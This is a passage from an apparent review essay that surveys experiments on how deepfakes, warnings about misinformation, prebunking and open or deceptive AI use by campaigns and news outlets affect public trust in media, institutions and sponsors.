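Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied genuine news in an environment that also contains deepfakes. They define "deepfake salience" as the combination of how plausible the deepfakes are and whether the platform signals their presence. In their online experiment, people found news from reliable sources more credible than other news and so shared it more. Highly plausible deepfakes weakened this advantage, especially when the platform had labelled the deepfake. Their preliminary study, *Content Matters* (2024),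 found that deepfakes carrying disinformation lowered the credibility of news.

This result should worry serious newspapers more than Altay's, because it concerns the advantage a reliable source has over others. In the calculation about official channels, a trusted source could gain by comparison, but here its advantage shrank. Both can be right, since the calculation assumed that readers keep the channels apart, and people scrolling through a feed that mixes newspapers with strangers' posts may not.

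### What people find for themselves

In these experiments, the researchers chose which fakes participants saw. In *Misinformation in action*, Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020) instead studied what people found on their own. They surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the November 2018 midterm elections. Of these, 227 agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the sites they visited between the two surveys. The researchers counted people as exposed if they had visited at least one site on an existing list of fake news sources.

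Exposure to fake news was associated with 5% lower trust in the mass media across the political spectrum, but with 4% higher trust in political institutions and 8% higher trust in Congress. Partisanship probably explains the higher trust in government, since Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and most of the fake news leaned to the right. In one popular fake story, Democrats were trying to discourage gun owners from voting. Moderates and conservatives who visited fake news sites trusted the government more, while strong liberals who visited them trusted it less.

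These findings are correlational, and Ognyanova and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but they did more than most to rule out other explanations. They controlled for party, ideology, news habits and each person's level of trust as measured in the first survey. They also checked whether right-leaning news in general would produce the same pattern. Legitimate right-leaning news was associated with more trust in the White House but not with less trust in the media, and adding visits to Fox News and Breitbart to the analysis did not change the estimates. But 227 people is a small sample, those willing to let researchers watch them browse may be unusual, and someone who was losing faith in the media that month might have gone looking for alternatives.

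*"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* gives some reason to take that last possibility seriously. It combined browsing records with an experiment, using national samples of Americans from the same year. The browsing records again linked visits to untrustworthy websites with a lower opinion of the media. In the experiment, the researchers randomly gave people either a false political article or a harmless one. One false article said the financier George Soros was sponsoring a migrant caravan, and another implied that Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner had played a role in the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

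The false articles made people believe their claims and say they were more likely to vote. The articles had no measurable effect on trust in the media or feelings towards it. The researchers concluded that people may read dubious sites because they already distrust the media.

The researchers acknowledge that a null result from a single false article is weak evidence about the effect of seeing many. They also suspect that it understates the effect, because a programming error showed all the participants a media-literacy lesson in the first round of the survey. Still, their experiment is the cleanest test available of whether reading a false article turns people against the news, and it found no effect.

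It also fits the other results. Someone who believes that Soros is paying for a caravan may think worse of Soros, but has no reason to think worse of the article that said so. Trust in the media fell among people who had reason to be suspicious, namely the Germans who heard that an item was fake and perhaps Altay's participants, who had to judge whether headlines were true. On this interpretation, a fake harms whoever it discredits if people believe it, and the channel that carried it if they suspect it or see it exposed. No single experiment has tested both effects, so this remains an interpretation of several studies that used different fakes and different questions.

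### Fakes that pass for real

If it is right, the quality of the fakes matters, and fakes have improved a great deal since 2020. The Obama clip contained a remark so out of character that half the viewers rejected it. For *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) used fakes that students had made with publicly available tools. The researchers asked 632 Americans about an invented ballot measure on housing assistance, then showed each person a real or AI-generated video for or against it. They did not mention that the video might be a deepfake until participants had given their opinions again and rated the speaker. The researchers then asked participants whether it was real.

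Among people who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it, 58.7% thought it was real, and the rest were unsure. The deepfakes changed opinions about as much as the real videos did, and viewers found the synthetic speakers as trustworthy as the real ones. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes gave the right answer 40.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who said they were not at all familiar with them.

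Across real and fake videos, 19.3% of guesses were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw a real video, roughly 22% of them called it a fake, which is more than the share who caught the actual fakes. This group was no better than chance, and perhaps slightly worse, at telling the two apart. About a quarter of participants were unsure, even after the researchers had told them to consider that the video might be a deepfake.

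The study did not measure whether the videos changed trust in news or government, so it offers only indirect evidence about that trust. In the British study, trust fell through viewers who sensed that something was off, and most viewers today would notice nothing wrong with a competent fake. Seeing a fake may therefore do less harm to general trust than it did in 2020, and more harm to the reputation of whoever the fake shows in a bad light. General trust would then fall when somebody reveals the fake, and the German experiment suggests that it would fall further if the fake had fooled people first. However, the speakers in the Utah videos argued about housing, and a fake of a famous politician saying something outrageous would still make people wonder whether it was real.

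People may also think less of a politician shown in a fake without believing the fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment on American and Dutch viewers in which deepfakes lowered opinions of the politician shown, even when viewers realised the video was fake. American viewers who watched a fake of Nancy Pelosi twice thought still less of her, although repetition did not make its claims more believable. This complicates the division between people who believe a fake and people who suspect it, since suspicion does not seem to fully protect the person shown.

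### Nobody to blame

None of these experiments named a sponsor of the fakes. The photograph of the bridge appeared in a social media post with no government behind it, and the false headlines were not attributed to anyone. The only deceivers the German participants could identify were the researchers. The experiments therefore provide rough evidence on L, the term for general loss of credibility in the sponsor's inequality, but none on R, the reputational loss to a named sponsor.

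When people can see who shared a fake, they may argue about that person instead of whether it is real. On 15 March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted what he said was a recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, talking with his deputy chief of operations. Gould accused the general of ordering an attack on civilians. Investigators later found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classified the replies to his post. Distrust of the source accounted for 37%, with some commenters accusing Gould of siding with the army's paramilitary enemies. Only 10.3% raised the use of AI. Others accepted the recording as real but disputed Gould's interpretation, in line with their own politics.

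People who reply to a post about a war don't represent the general public, and there was no comparison group. But the pattern differs greatly from what an experiment with an anonymous clip would suggest. Commenters were far more likely to express distrust of the source than to mention the use of AI, and their distrust mostly followed their political views. Gould may not have made the recording, so even here the anger may not have been directed at whoever was responsible.

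Another limitation is that most of the experiments measured trust within minutes of showing the fake, when any effect is likely to be strongest. In a week-long experiment described by PsyPost, most of the damage to the politicians had faded by the end, so a single exposure may matter less than the first measurement suggests. But outside the laboratory, people might see several fakes in a week, each before the effect of the last has worn off. No experiment here repeated the exposure for months, partly because deliberately feeding people falsehoods for so long would be hard to justify. Ognyanova and colleagues did observe people in their ordinary lives for about a month, which was more realistic but gave less certainty about cause.

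## What warnings about fakes do to trust

Only 4.1% of the British viewers in Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment had already seen its fake Obama video, but the press has written a lot about the danger of deepfakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found 11,700 articles on deepfakes on five popular American news sites, and 62.5% of the articles used words such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". If trust falls because people come to think fakes are common, such articles could lower it even if no one sees a fake.

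News of a discovered operation adds to this coverage, so one story can damage both the sponsor's reputation (R in the sponsor's inequality) and everyone else's credibility (L).

### Real videos that people disbelieved

Ternovski and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2020. For one, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, then made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 Americans watched either the real recording or the deepfake. About half saw a notice above the video warning that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The notice did not mention the video itself.

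Everyone then rated, from −3 to +3, how much they agreed that a computer had doctored the video. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points among people who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people who watched the real recording. Viewers could not tell the two apart with or without the notice. In signal detection terms, the notice raised their threshold for belief but not their sensitivity to the difference.

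The other experiment used a real clip of a real politician, because a made-up one with an outlandish policy invites suspicion. In a 2002 debate, Mitt Romney, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, 24.2% of those who saw no notice thought the clip was fake, compared with 34.6% of those who saw the notice. Later in the survey, people who had seen the notice were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

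The notice appeared directly above the clip, so a participant could reasonably wonder why the researchers had put it there if the clip was genuine. That makes it more like a label on a single item than an article read a week earlier. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a doubtful video, and they did not measure how quickly the suspicion faded. They also warn against extending the result to all information about deepfakes, since their notice was deliberately alarmist.

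People also mistake real footage for fakes outside the laboratory. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad with a deepfake video of them vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

### Doubts about true news

A warning might also make people doubt ordinary news unrelated to deepfakes. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) tested this in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* by having 1,305 Americans read one text each and then rate the credibility of four true headlines from 0 to 100. Some read a false article, such as one denying that people cause climate change. Others read the false article followed by a fact-check, an article warning that misinformation was everywhere, or a public service announcement explaining that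 most people see little of it. A control group read about the restoration of a painting.

People who had read the warning found the true headlines less credible than the control group did. So did people who had read the false article, unless they had then read the fact-check, which suggests that a prompt correction can undo the harm. People who had read the reassuring announcement found the headlines more credible than those who had read the warning, but no more credible than the control group did. Nobody read both the warning and the announcement, so the experiment cannot show whether reassurance repairs the damage done by a warning.

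Van der Meer and colleagues used four headlines, all true, because they wanted to imitate a normal news diet and thought fake headlines would themselves arouse suspicion. The study therefore could not test whether the warning also made people better at rejecting false news, a benefit that might have justified some loss of belief in true news.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured both. In late 2022 they recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong and showed each of them two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts carried a fact-check, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Each kind came in a common version and one that the researchers redesigned to do less harm. The redesigned fact-check focused on the claim rather than the politician who made it, the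 tips taught people to spot bias, and the news coverage added that misinformation is not widespread. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

| What people saw | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that blames a politician | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | no clear effect |
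| Fact-check of the claim | −0.37 | no clear effect | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Tips on spotting bias | no clear effect | +0.10 | no clear effect | +0.16 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 | no clear effect | +0.13 |
| News coverage that adds context | −0.27 | +0.13 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

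Hoes and colleagues' results are more mixed than their summary, which states that all the interventions reduced belief in false information and also harmed the credibility of true information. In Hong Kong, nothing had a statistically significant effect. In the United States, the ordinary tips reduced belief in false claims without measurably reducing belief in true ones, while in Poland only the fact-checks reduced belief in false claims. American participants became better at telling true from false only after the fact-checks, and Polish participants became worse at it after the news coverage without context.

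Americans' doubt rose by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or between a seventh and a fifth of a standard deviation. These increases are small, but ordinary news coverage raised Americans' doubt about true claims almost as much as about false ones. Since people read far more true stories than false ones, a reader who stayed this doubtful outside the study would lose mostly true beliefs.

The redesigned versions did no better than the common ones. More than a third of participants could not identify the message they had just read, so the differences may have been too subtle to notice. Hoes and colleagues also suspect that "not widespread" was too vague, and that readers needed a number to grasp how rare misinformation is.

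### Trust in institutions

The same participants also rated their trust in journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, university professors, social media and the government, each on a seven-point scale. In all three countries, most of the messages left both overall trust and trust in each institution unchanged, and Hoes and colleagues rejected every prediction they had made about trust.

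These findings are consistent, because someone can become more hesitant about a sentence on a Facebook page without revising her opinion of scientists, which she has formed over many years. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, the hesitation and all the other effects, including the useful ones, had gone. A public that hears such warnings every week might react differently, but the experiment exposed each person only once.

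People may also become uneasy about the political system as a whole. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, gave some Americans an alarming account of disinformation and others a balanced one. The alarming account made people think disinformation was more dangerous, lowered their satisfaction with the current state of democracy and raised their support for heavy restrictions on online speech. It did not reduce their support for democracy itself. The balanced account made people think disinformation was less dangerous, without lowering their satisfaction with democracy or raising their support for restrictions.

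Satisfaction with democracy is different from trust in a ministry, and people who have just learned that public debate is full of liars have some reason to be less satisfied. The finding about speech is more awkward for governments that issue warnings, because an alarming warning may win them support for new powers over the press and social media while their citizens become less satisfied with how the country works.

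Balanced warnings helped when Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured political attitudes, but when Hoes and colleagues measured belief in true statements, the version with context was no better. The two studies used different warning texts, so both results may hold. A balanced warning may not harm people's view of democracy but still make them hesitate to believe the next thing they read.

### Learning what AI can do

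The warnings so far concerned misinformation in general or deepfake video. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a short lesson about generative AI on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news report, with a photograph, about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another group learned how to use the same tools to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then looked at four real and four AI-made news items and judged whether each event had happened.

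People who had watched the Putin video had 16% higher odds of judging an item false than the control group. For someone who would otherwise reject 52% of items, that means rejecting about 56%. They were no better at telling real items from fake ones. The whole sample did poorly at this, with an average d′ of only 0.15, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart. Many of those who watched the Putin video wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

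The potato video produced a smaller increase, which could be due to chance. But its effect did not differ reliably from the Putin video's either, so the study doesn't show whether people react to the warning or just to learning what the tools can do.

The evidence is also weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that such information makes news less believable. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's response bias, the three groups differed no more than chance would produce. The difference appeared only in an analysis that counted each person's eight answers separately, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The result does agree with the larger experiments in Poland and the United States.

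### A newspaper that tested its own readers

All of these researchers asked people what they believed. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what people did next. The researchers worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper that employs one of the four.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025 the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and some website visitors by pop-up, to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers. The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The others had to name the countries where a similar set of photographs was taken. Readers got 88.4% of the geography questions right but only 28% of the AI questions, where guessing among the four answers (left, right, both or neither) would have scored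 25%. The quiz therefore warned readers about AI images by giving them questions they mostly got wrong.

Participants' concern about disinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, even though the average answer was already near the top of the scale. Their stated trust fell for every outlet in the survey, including the newspaper that had set the quiz.

| Outlet | Average trust in the control group (maximum 3) | Fall after the AI quiz, in points | Fall in standard deviations |
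|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.06 |

These changes are tiny. The newspaper's own loss is the same as if about one reader in fifty had marked it down by one point. The researchers could detect a shift too small for any editor to notice because they had more than 17,000 participants.

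Campante and colleagues reported a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 working-paper abstract, but about 0.05 in their July 2026 slides. The newer figure describes a typical single outlet, as in the table. The older one matches the fall in an index that combines the outlets, which was 0.037 points, or 0.09 of the index's standard deviation of 0.397. Readers differ less on the index than on most single outlets, because their likes and dislikes of particular outlets partly cancel out, so a fall of similar size in points equals more standard deviations. The 0.05 figure is the better guide to the fall in trust in any one institution.

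People who had taken the AI quiz trusted the newspaper slightly less, but over the next three days they visited its pages 2.5% more often than the control group. The gap shrank over the following weeks, and from the sixth day on it was too small to distinguish from chance. Heavy readers accounted for the increase, while light readers did not change their habits. The extra visits went mainly to political and economic news. The quiz had no effect on how much people said they would pay for news.

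The effect on subscriptions took longer to appear. After two months the difference could still have been chance, but after five months retention was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group. Roughly 3% of its members had cancelled, compared with 4% of the control group, a cancellation rate nearly a third lower. The researchers estimate that the newspaper would gain about €456,000 a year from this. However, the difference comes to fewer than 40 of the 6,158 readers whose subscriptions they could follow, so the experiment needs repeating at other newspapers.

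Campante and colleagues checked several other explanations for the extra visits, such as the AI quiz being more fun or its difficulty making readers want to prove themselves. Leaving out visits to other surveys on the site did not change the result, and readers did not click on more articles about AI. Members of the control group who found the geography questions hard behaved like those who found them easy. Both the extra concern and the extra visits came mostly from readers who found the AI quiz hard, which we would expect if failing at it was what mattered, though the researchers could not assign difficulty at random.

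### Why readers may turn to a source they trust less

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a noisy version of the truth. The noisier an outlet is (the greater its variance, σ), the less they want it. AI fakes add noise, Δ, to every outlet, but a newspaper that checks its material lets through only a fraction α of it, so its accuracy falls less.

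As an invented example, suppose a reader divides her attention between a newspaper with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 4, in proportion to their accuracy (one divided by the variance). The newspaper gets 80% of her attention. Fakes then add 4 to the feed's variance. If the newspaper's checks stop 90% of that added variance, its own variance rises to 1.4 and its share of her attention rises to 85%, although she should trust it slightly less than before. If the checks stop only half, its variance rises to 3 and its share falls to 73%, even though it is still more accurate than the feed. In this example, the newspaper gains attention only if α, the share of the added variance that gets past its checks, is below a quarter.

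In an extended version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking. As misinformation spreads, they generally spend more, and the trustworthy ones can charge higher prices.

The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment gives some support to the idea that a channel people can recognise and already trust may gain by comparison when fakes multiply. The extra visits came from readers who went to a source they knew rather than arriving through social media. Reliable sources lost some of their advantage in Miotto and colleagues' experiment, but there the news shared a platform with the deepfakes.

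Few institutions are regarded as highly as the newspaper was by the participants in this experiment. About 94% of them paid for it, and they rated it 2.91 out of 3. If citizens regard a ministry the way these readers regard Bild, the ministry cannot expect them to turn to it when they are worried about fakes. The experiment also did not involve an institution that was behind the fakes. A government whose own forgeries were in the news would presumably do worse than a newspaper warning about other people's.

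In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the quiz on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. The sample was large enough to rule out an increase in concern as big as the first one, but for most outlets it was too small to rule out falls in trust as slight as those of 2025. The researchers present the survey as evidence about the quiz's longer-run effects, which would mean the worry wore off within a year. That is hard to establish with a different sample, and by 2026 readers may already have known that AI pictures look real.

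### Warnings built to avoid the damage

Warning people that fakes exist gives them a reason to doubt but doesn't help them decide what to doubt, so several researchers have tried to teach something more useful. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, looked for persuasion methods that recur across false claims. They used a language model to sort 214,646 claims in 51 languages, most of which fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, and arranged the results into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fabrication and appeals to fear tended to occur together.

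They turned this into a briefing with practice examples and a reminder that a claim can be true even when it is presented with a persuasive technique. Without the reminder, the briefing lowered the belief of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in true claims but not in false ones. With the reminder, the model's judgement improved. This suggests that learning to spot manipulation is of limited use without knowing that honest people also appeal to fear and quote experts.

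Guo and colleagues then tested 749 American adults. Each received the full briefing, the techniques alone, the reminder alone, a simple prompt to consider accuracy, or nothing. They rated their belief in 20 claims from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and 13 were written by AI to be false. Belief in the true claims averaged 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on topics people found unfamiliar and by 0.04 points for claims on familiar topics.

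A gain on unfamiliar claims would be useful, since people don't need a briefing to judge what they already know. But participants reported their familiarity only after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers, and 15% of those assigned to a briefing on the techniques dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. The evidence that the briefing does no harm also has limits. The researchers had decided in advance to count belief in true claims as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The losses Hoes and colleagues found in the United States were all smaller than that, so similar losses here could have counted as no change. The nearly identical averages are reassuring, but groups of about 150 people are too small to settle whether the briefing does harm.

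The briefing is a form of inoculation, or prebunking, which shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they will recognise it later. Psychologists have argued for years over whether this improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. A reanalysis of eight studies, including studies of the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, found that players answered "false" more often to everything and became no better at telling true from false.

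*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. The meta-analysis draws on about four times as many studies and separates the ability to distinguish news (d′) from general scepticism (response bias), as a fair test must. Its co-author Sander van der Linden has published on inoculation since 2017 and has an interest in the answer, as any expert in a small field does.

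The meta-analysis covers games and videos that teach specific techniques. Ternovski and colleagues, and van der Meer and colleagues, tested messages that only announced a danger, and these warnings made people doubt the Romney clip or the true headlines. The good results for training games therefore do not show that a general alert from a government or newspaper would not cause similar doubt.

In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), Pfänder and Altay describe a broader, ongoing meta-analysis that will apply signal detection to the original data from many kinds of intervention, including labels and literacy courses. They point out that researchers have usually judged interventions by discernment alone, which can hide a rise in general scepticism. By June 2025 they had processed 13 experiments with about 18,650 participants, and concluded that it was not yet clear whether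 such interventions help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical.

### A warning that raised trust

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tried to protect the American election system. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Some first learned why certain rumours were wrong, either from an article by GPT-4o or, more often, by talking to a chatbot built on it. The others got AI-written material on neutral topics, such as planning when to vote. Everybody then read two short published articles making the false claims, for example that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

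The prebunking immediately lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers questioned 4,385 of the same people again after the election, agreement was still 0.20 points lower. Confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately rose by 0.16 points, and most among Republicans, who had started with the least confidence. People's confidence in their own ballot and in their county's count did not change.

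Unlike the deepfake notice, the message Linegar and colleagues gave voters contained a reason to trust as well as a reason to doubt. It explained how officials keep electoral rolls and run elections, using facts that came partly from the government's cybersecurity agency. The written article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, though too few people received the article for a close comparison.

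The prebunking reduced belief in rumours it had not mentioned by 0.48 points, more than it reduced belief in those it had mentioned. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broad resistance to false claims about elections. It could also be a general reluctance to believe reports of electoral wrongdoing, including true ones, which they did not test. The rise in confidence in the election fits either interpretation. A public authority that uses this method has to be accurate about its own conduct, since people who have learned to dismiss accusations against it may dismiss a justified one.

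By the second interview, after the election, the gain in confidence had shrunk to 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The Republicans had won by then, and Republican voters' confidence in the count had risen by about one point relative to other voters', roughly six times the initial gain from prebunking.

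## Experiments on sponsors caught using deception

People rarely learn who ran an influence operation, so the reputational cost R is hard to observe outside experiments, where researchers can tell participants who was responsible. The largest such experiments that involve AI are about American political parties.

### Voters who disapproved but did not punish

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies conducted in the United States between April and June 2024, with predictions and analyses registered in advance.

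The first was a survey of 1,199 people, sampled to resemble the electorate. It described 15 ways campaigns use AI. Five were deceptive, such as deepfakes of an opponent or bots posing as ordinary supporters. Five helped campaigns reach voters, for instance by testing messages, and five helped with internal work such as transcription. Each person judged three uses of each type.

Between 64% and 70% of respondents said each deceptive use violated the norms of campaigning, compared with 55% to 59% for using AI to reach voters and 48% for using it to decide where to spend a campaign's resources. But 64% also objected to AI that handled conversations with volunteers and supporters, about as many as objected to deceptive robocalls.

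In the second study, 1,985 people read about one of the three types of use, or about none if they were in the control group. Those who read about deception were more worried and more likely to see a norm violation than the other groups, but they did not rate the parties less favourably or think elections less fair.

That text did not accuse a particular party, so the third study used texts that did. Jungherr and colleagues recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's deception were more likely than the control group to say that campaigns had broken a norm, but they rated their party as favourably as before. Neither opponents of the accused party nor independents lowered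 their ratings of it.

A null result can occur because a study was too small to detect an effect, so Jungherr and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. The tests ruled out a substantial shift in any group. But with about 500 people reading each version, the study would probably have missed a fall much smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, and it could not have detected a loss as small as the Munich newspaper's after its AI quiz.

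People's opinion of AI did change. In the second study, people who had read about deception were more likely than the control group to support a complete stop to AI development and use (38% against 29%), and they reported feeling less in control of their own lives. In the third study, Democrats became more favourable to a ban whichever party had used deception. Much of the harm from the parties' deception thus falls on companies that build AI and on campaigns that use it honestly.

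### Why the party escaped

Jungherr and colleagues explain the lack of a penalty by partisan motivated reasoning, the tendency to excuse or discount bad news about one's own side. This fits the supporters well, since they could see that their party had done something wrong but continued to like the party.

That explanation fits opponents and independents badly. Jungherr and colleagues had expected both groups to react strongly, since neither has any reason to excuse the accused party. Opponents may have had little room to think worse of a party they already disliked, but that cannot be true of most independents. There are at least three other possible reasons for the lack of a strong reaction. First, the text described what some candidates had done, while the question asked about the whole party. Second, participants may have assumed that politicians deceive people anyway, in which case they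 learned nothing new. Almost two thirds of the 3,333 news articles on AI in American elections that the researchers analysed dealt with deception, so the control group had probably heard about it too. Third, a few sentences of text may be too weak to change a long-held opinion. Jungherr and colleagues warn that repeated exposure, with pictures and news coverage, could have larger effects.

Whether the result carries over to a state agency depends on which of these explanations is right. If loyalty protected the parties, an election office or a health service is more likely to lose trust, because few people identify with it as they do with a party. A voter who dislikes a party's methods can also still prefer its tax policy, but a health service is of little use to someone deciding whether to accept a vaccine if she thinks it is lying. If participants didn't mind the deception because they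 expected politicians to lie, an agency they had thought honest has more trust to lose. But if the agency takes its orders from an elected government, that government's supporters might excuse it, which in a polarised country could be half the public.

### Candidates nobody had heard of

Another American experiment from 2024 did find a penalty. Scott Brennen's team at New York University tested the disclaimers that some states require on political ads made with generative AI, using fictional candidates and about 1,000 participants. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) quotes Brennen: "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI." Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that 20 states had such rules by then.

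How much people already know about a sponsor probably matters a great deal. A voter might judge how often someone deceives her by counting the cases she remembers. If she knows of ten statements by a newcomer, one of them deceptive, a second deception raises her estimate from 10% to 18%. If she knows of a thousand statements by a major party, a hundred of them deceptive, one more leaves her estimate at about 10%. People know little about a fictional candidate beyond the disclaimer on an advertisement, whereas the Democratic and Republican parties have been in public view for more than a century.

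This favours large, familiar sponsors over the fronts they set up. An invented think tank has no reputation to draw on once exposed, but its sponsor can discard it and found another. The arithmetic also treats each lie as a single event, whereas the discovery of one covert network suggests that there are others. A citizen who learns that her government ran 300 fake accounts may reasonably reconsider much of what she has read. If she had thought an institution honest, one discovery could therefore damage her trust in it more than the arithmetic implies.

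The disclaimer itself may also have caused some of the effect. According to Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that viewers mistrusted an advertisement's message more when it carried an AI disclosure, even if the advertisement contained nothing made by AI. Consultants make these advertisements and have an interest in showing that disclosure laws do harm. Still, the finding raises the possibility that people mark sponsors down for using AI rather than for deceiving anyone.

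### What AI costs a sponsor that is open about it

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with sponsors that use AI openly, in a study of 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote down a political or social issue that mattered to them personally, then read a description of a campaign that took a different position on it and wanted to talk to them. Half were told they would talk to a human campaigner and half to an AI chatbot. The campaign's purpose was either to inform them or to persuade them. Nobody took part in a conversation.

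The table gives the average change on scales from 1 to 7. The first and third columns of figures compare a chatbot with a person, and the second and fourth compare persuading with informing.

| What participants rated | US: chatbot | US: persuasion | UK: chatbot | UK: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.38 | +0.48 | +0.40 |
| Threat to their freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.87 | +0.27 | +0.79 |
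| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.57 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.42 | +0.50 | +0.56 |
| Willingness to take part | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.23 |

Using a chatbot worsened views of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, even though no deceit was involved. Deceptive use of AI worsened views of the Democrats and the Republicans by less than this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that people object to a machine doing a job they consider a person's. Their results support this: participants agreed more strongly that such outreach "is not how campaigns should operate" when they read about a chatbot, and the chatbot increased agreement more than persuasive intent did. A human who tried to persuade them, by contrast, mostly made them feel that their freedom was under threat.

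Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that using a chatbot and trying to persuade people would together harm views of an organisation by more than the sum of their separate effects. The results did not support this. In Britain, using a chatbot worsened views of the organisation by about 0.63 points when the campaign was meant only to inform people, but by about 0.33 points when it was meant to persuade them. In America, the difference between these effects was too small to distinguish from chance.

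Participants were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the person, and not very willing in either case. A campaign that counted its conversations would not see that it was losing goodwill.

Two features of the design probably increase the penalty. The campaign always took the opposing side on an issue the participant cared about, and it was unnamed, so, like the fictional candidates, it had no reputation. In America, the penalty was smaller among people with warmer feelings towards those who disagreed with them, and in both countries it was larger among people who thought AI risky. The penalty might be much smaller when the chatbot comes from a party the participant supports.

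News organisations have also used AI openly, and they are more like a ministry than a campaign is, because their work depends on people believing them. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026), an online experiment with 1,171 participants, found that AI-generated images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, regardless of how the organisation disclosed them. People reacted more favourably when the organisation said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave no reason.

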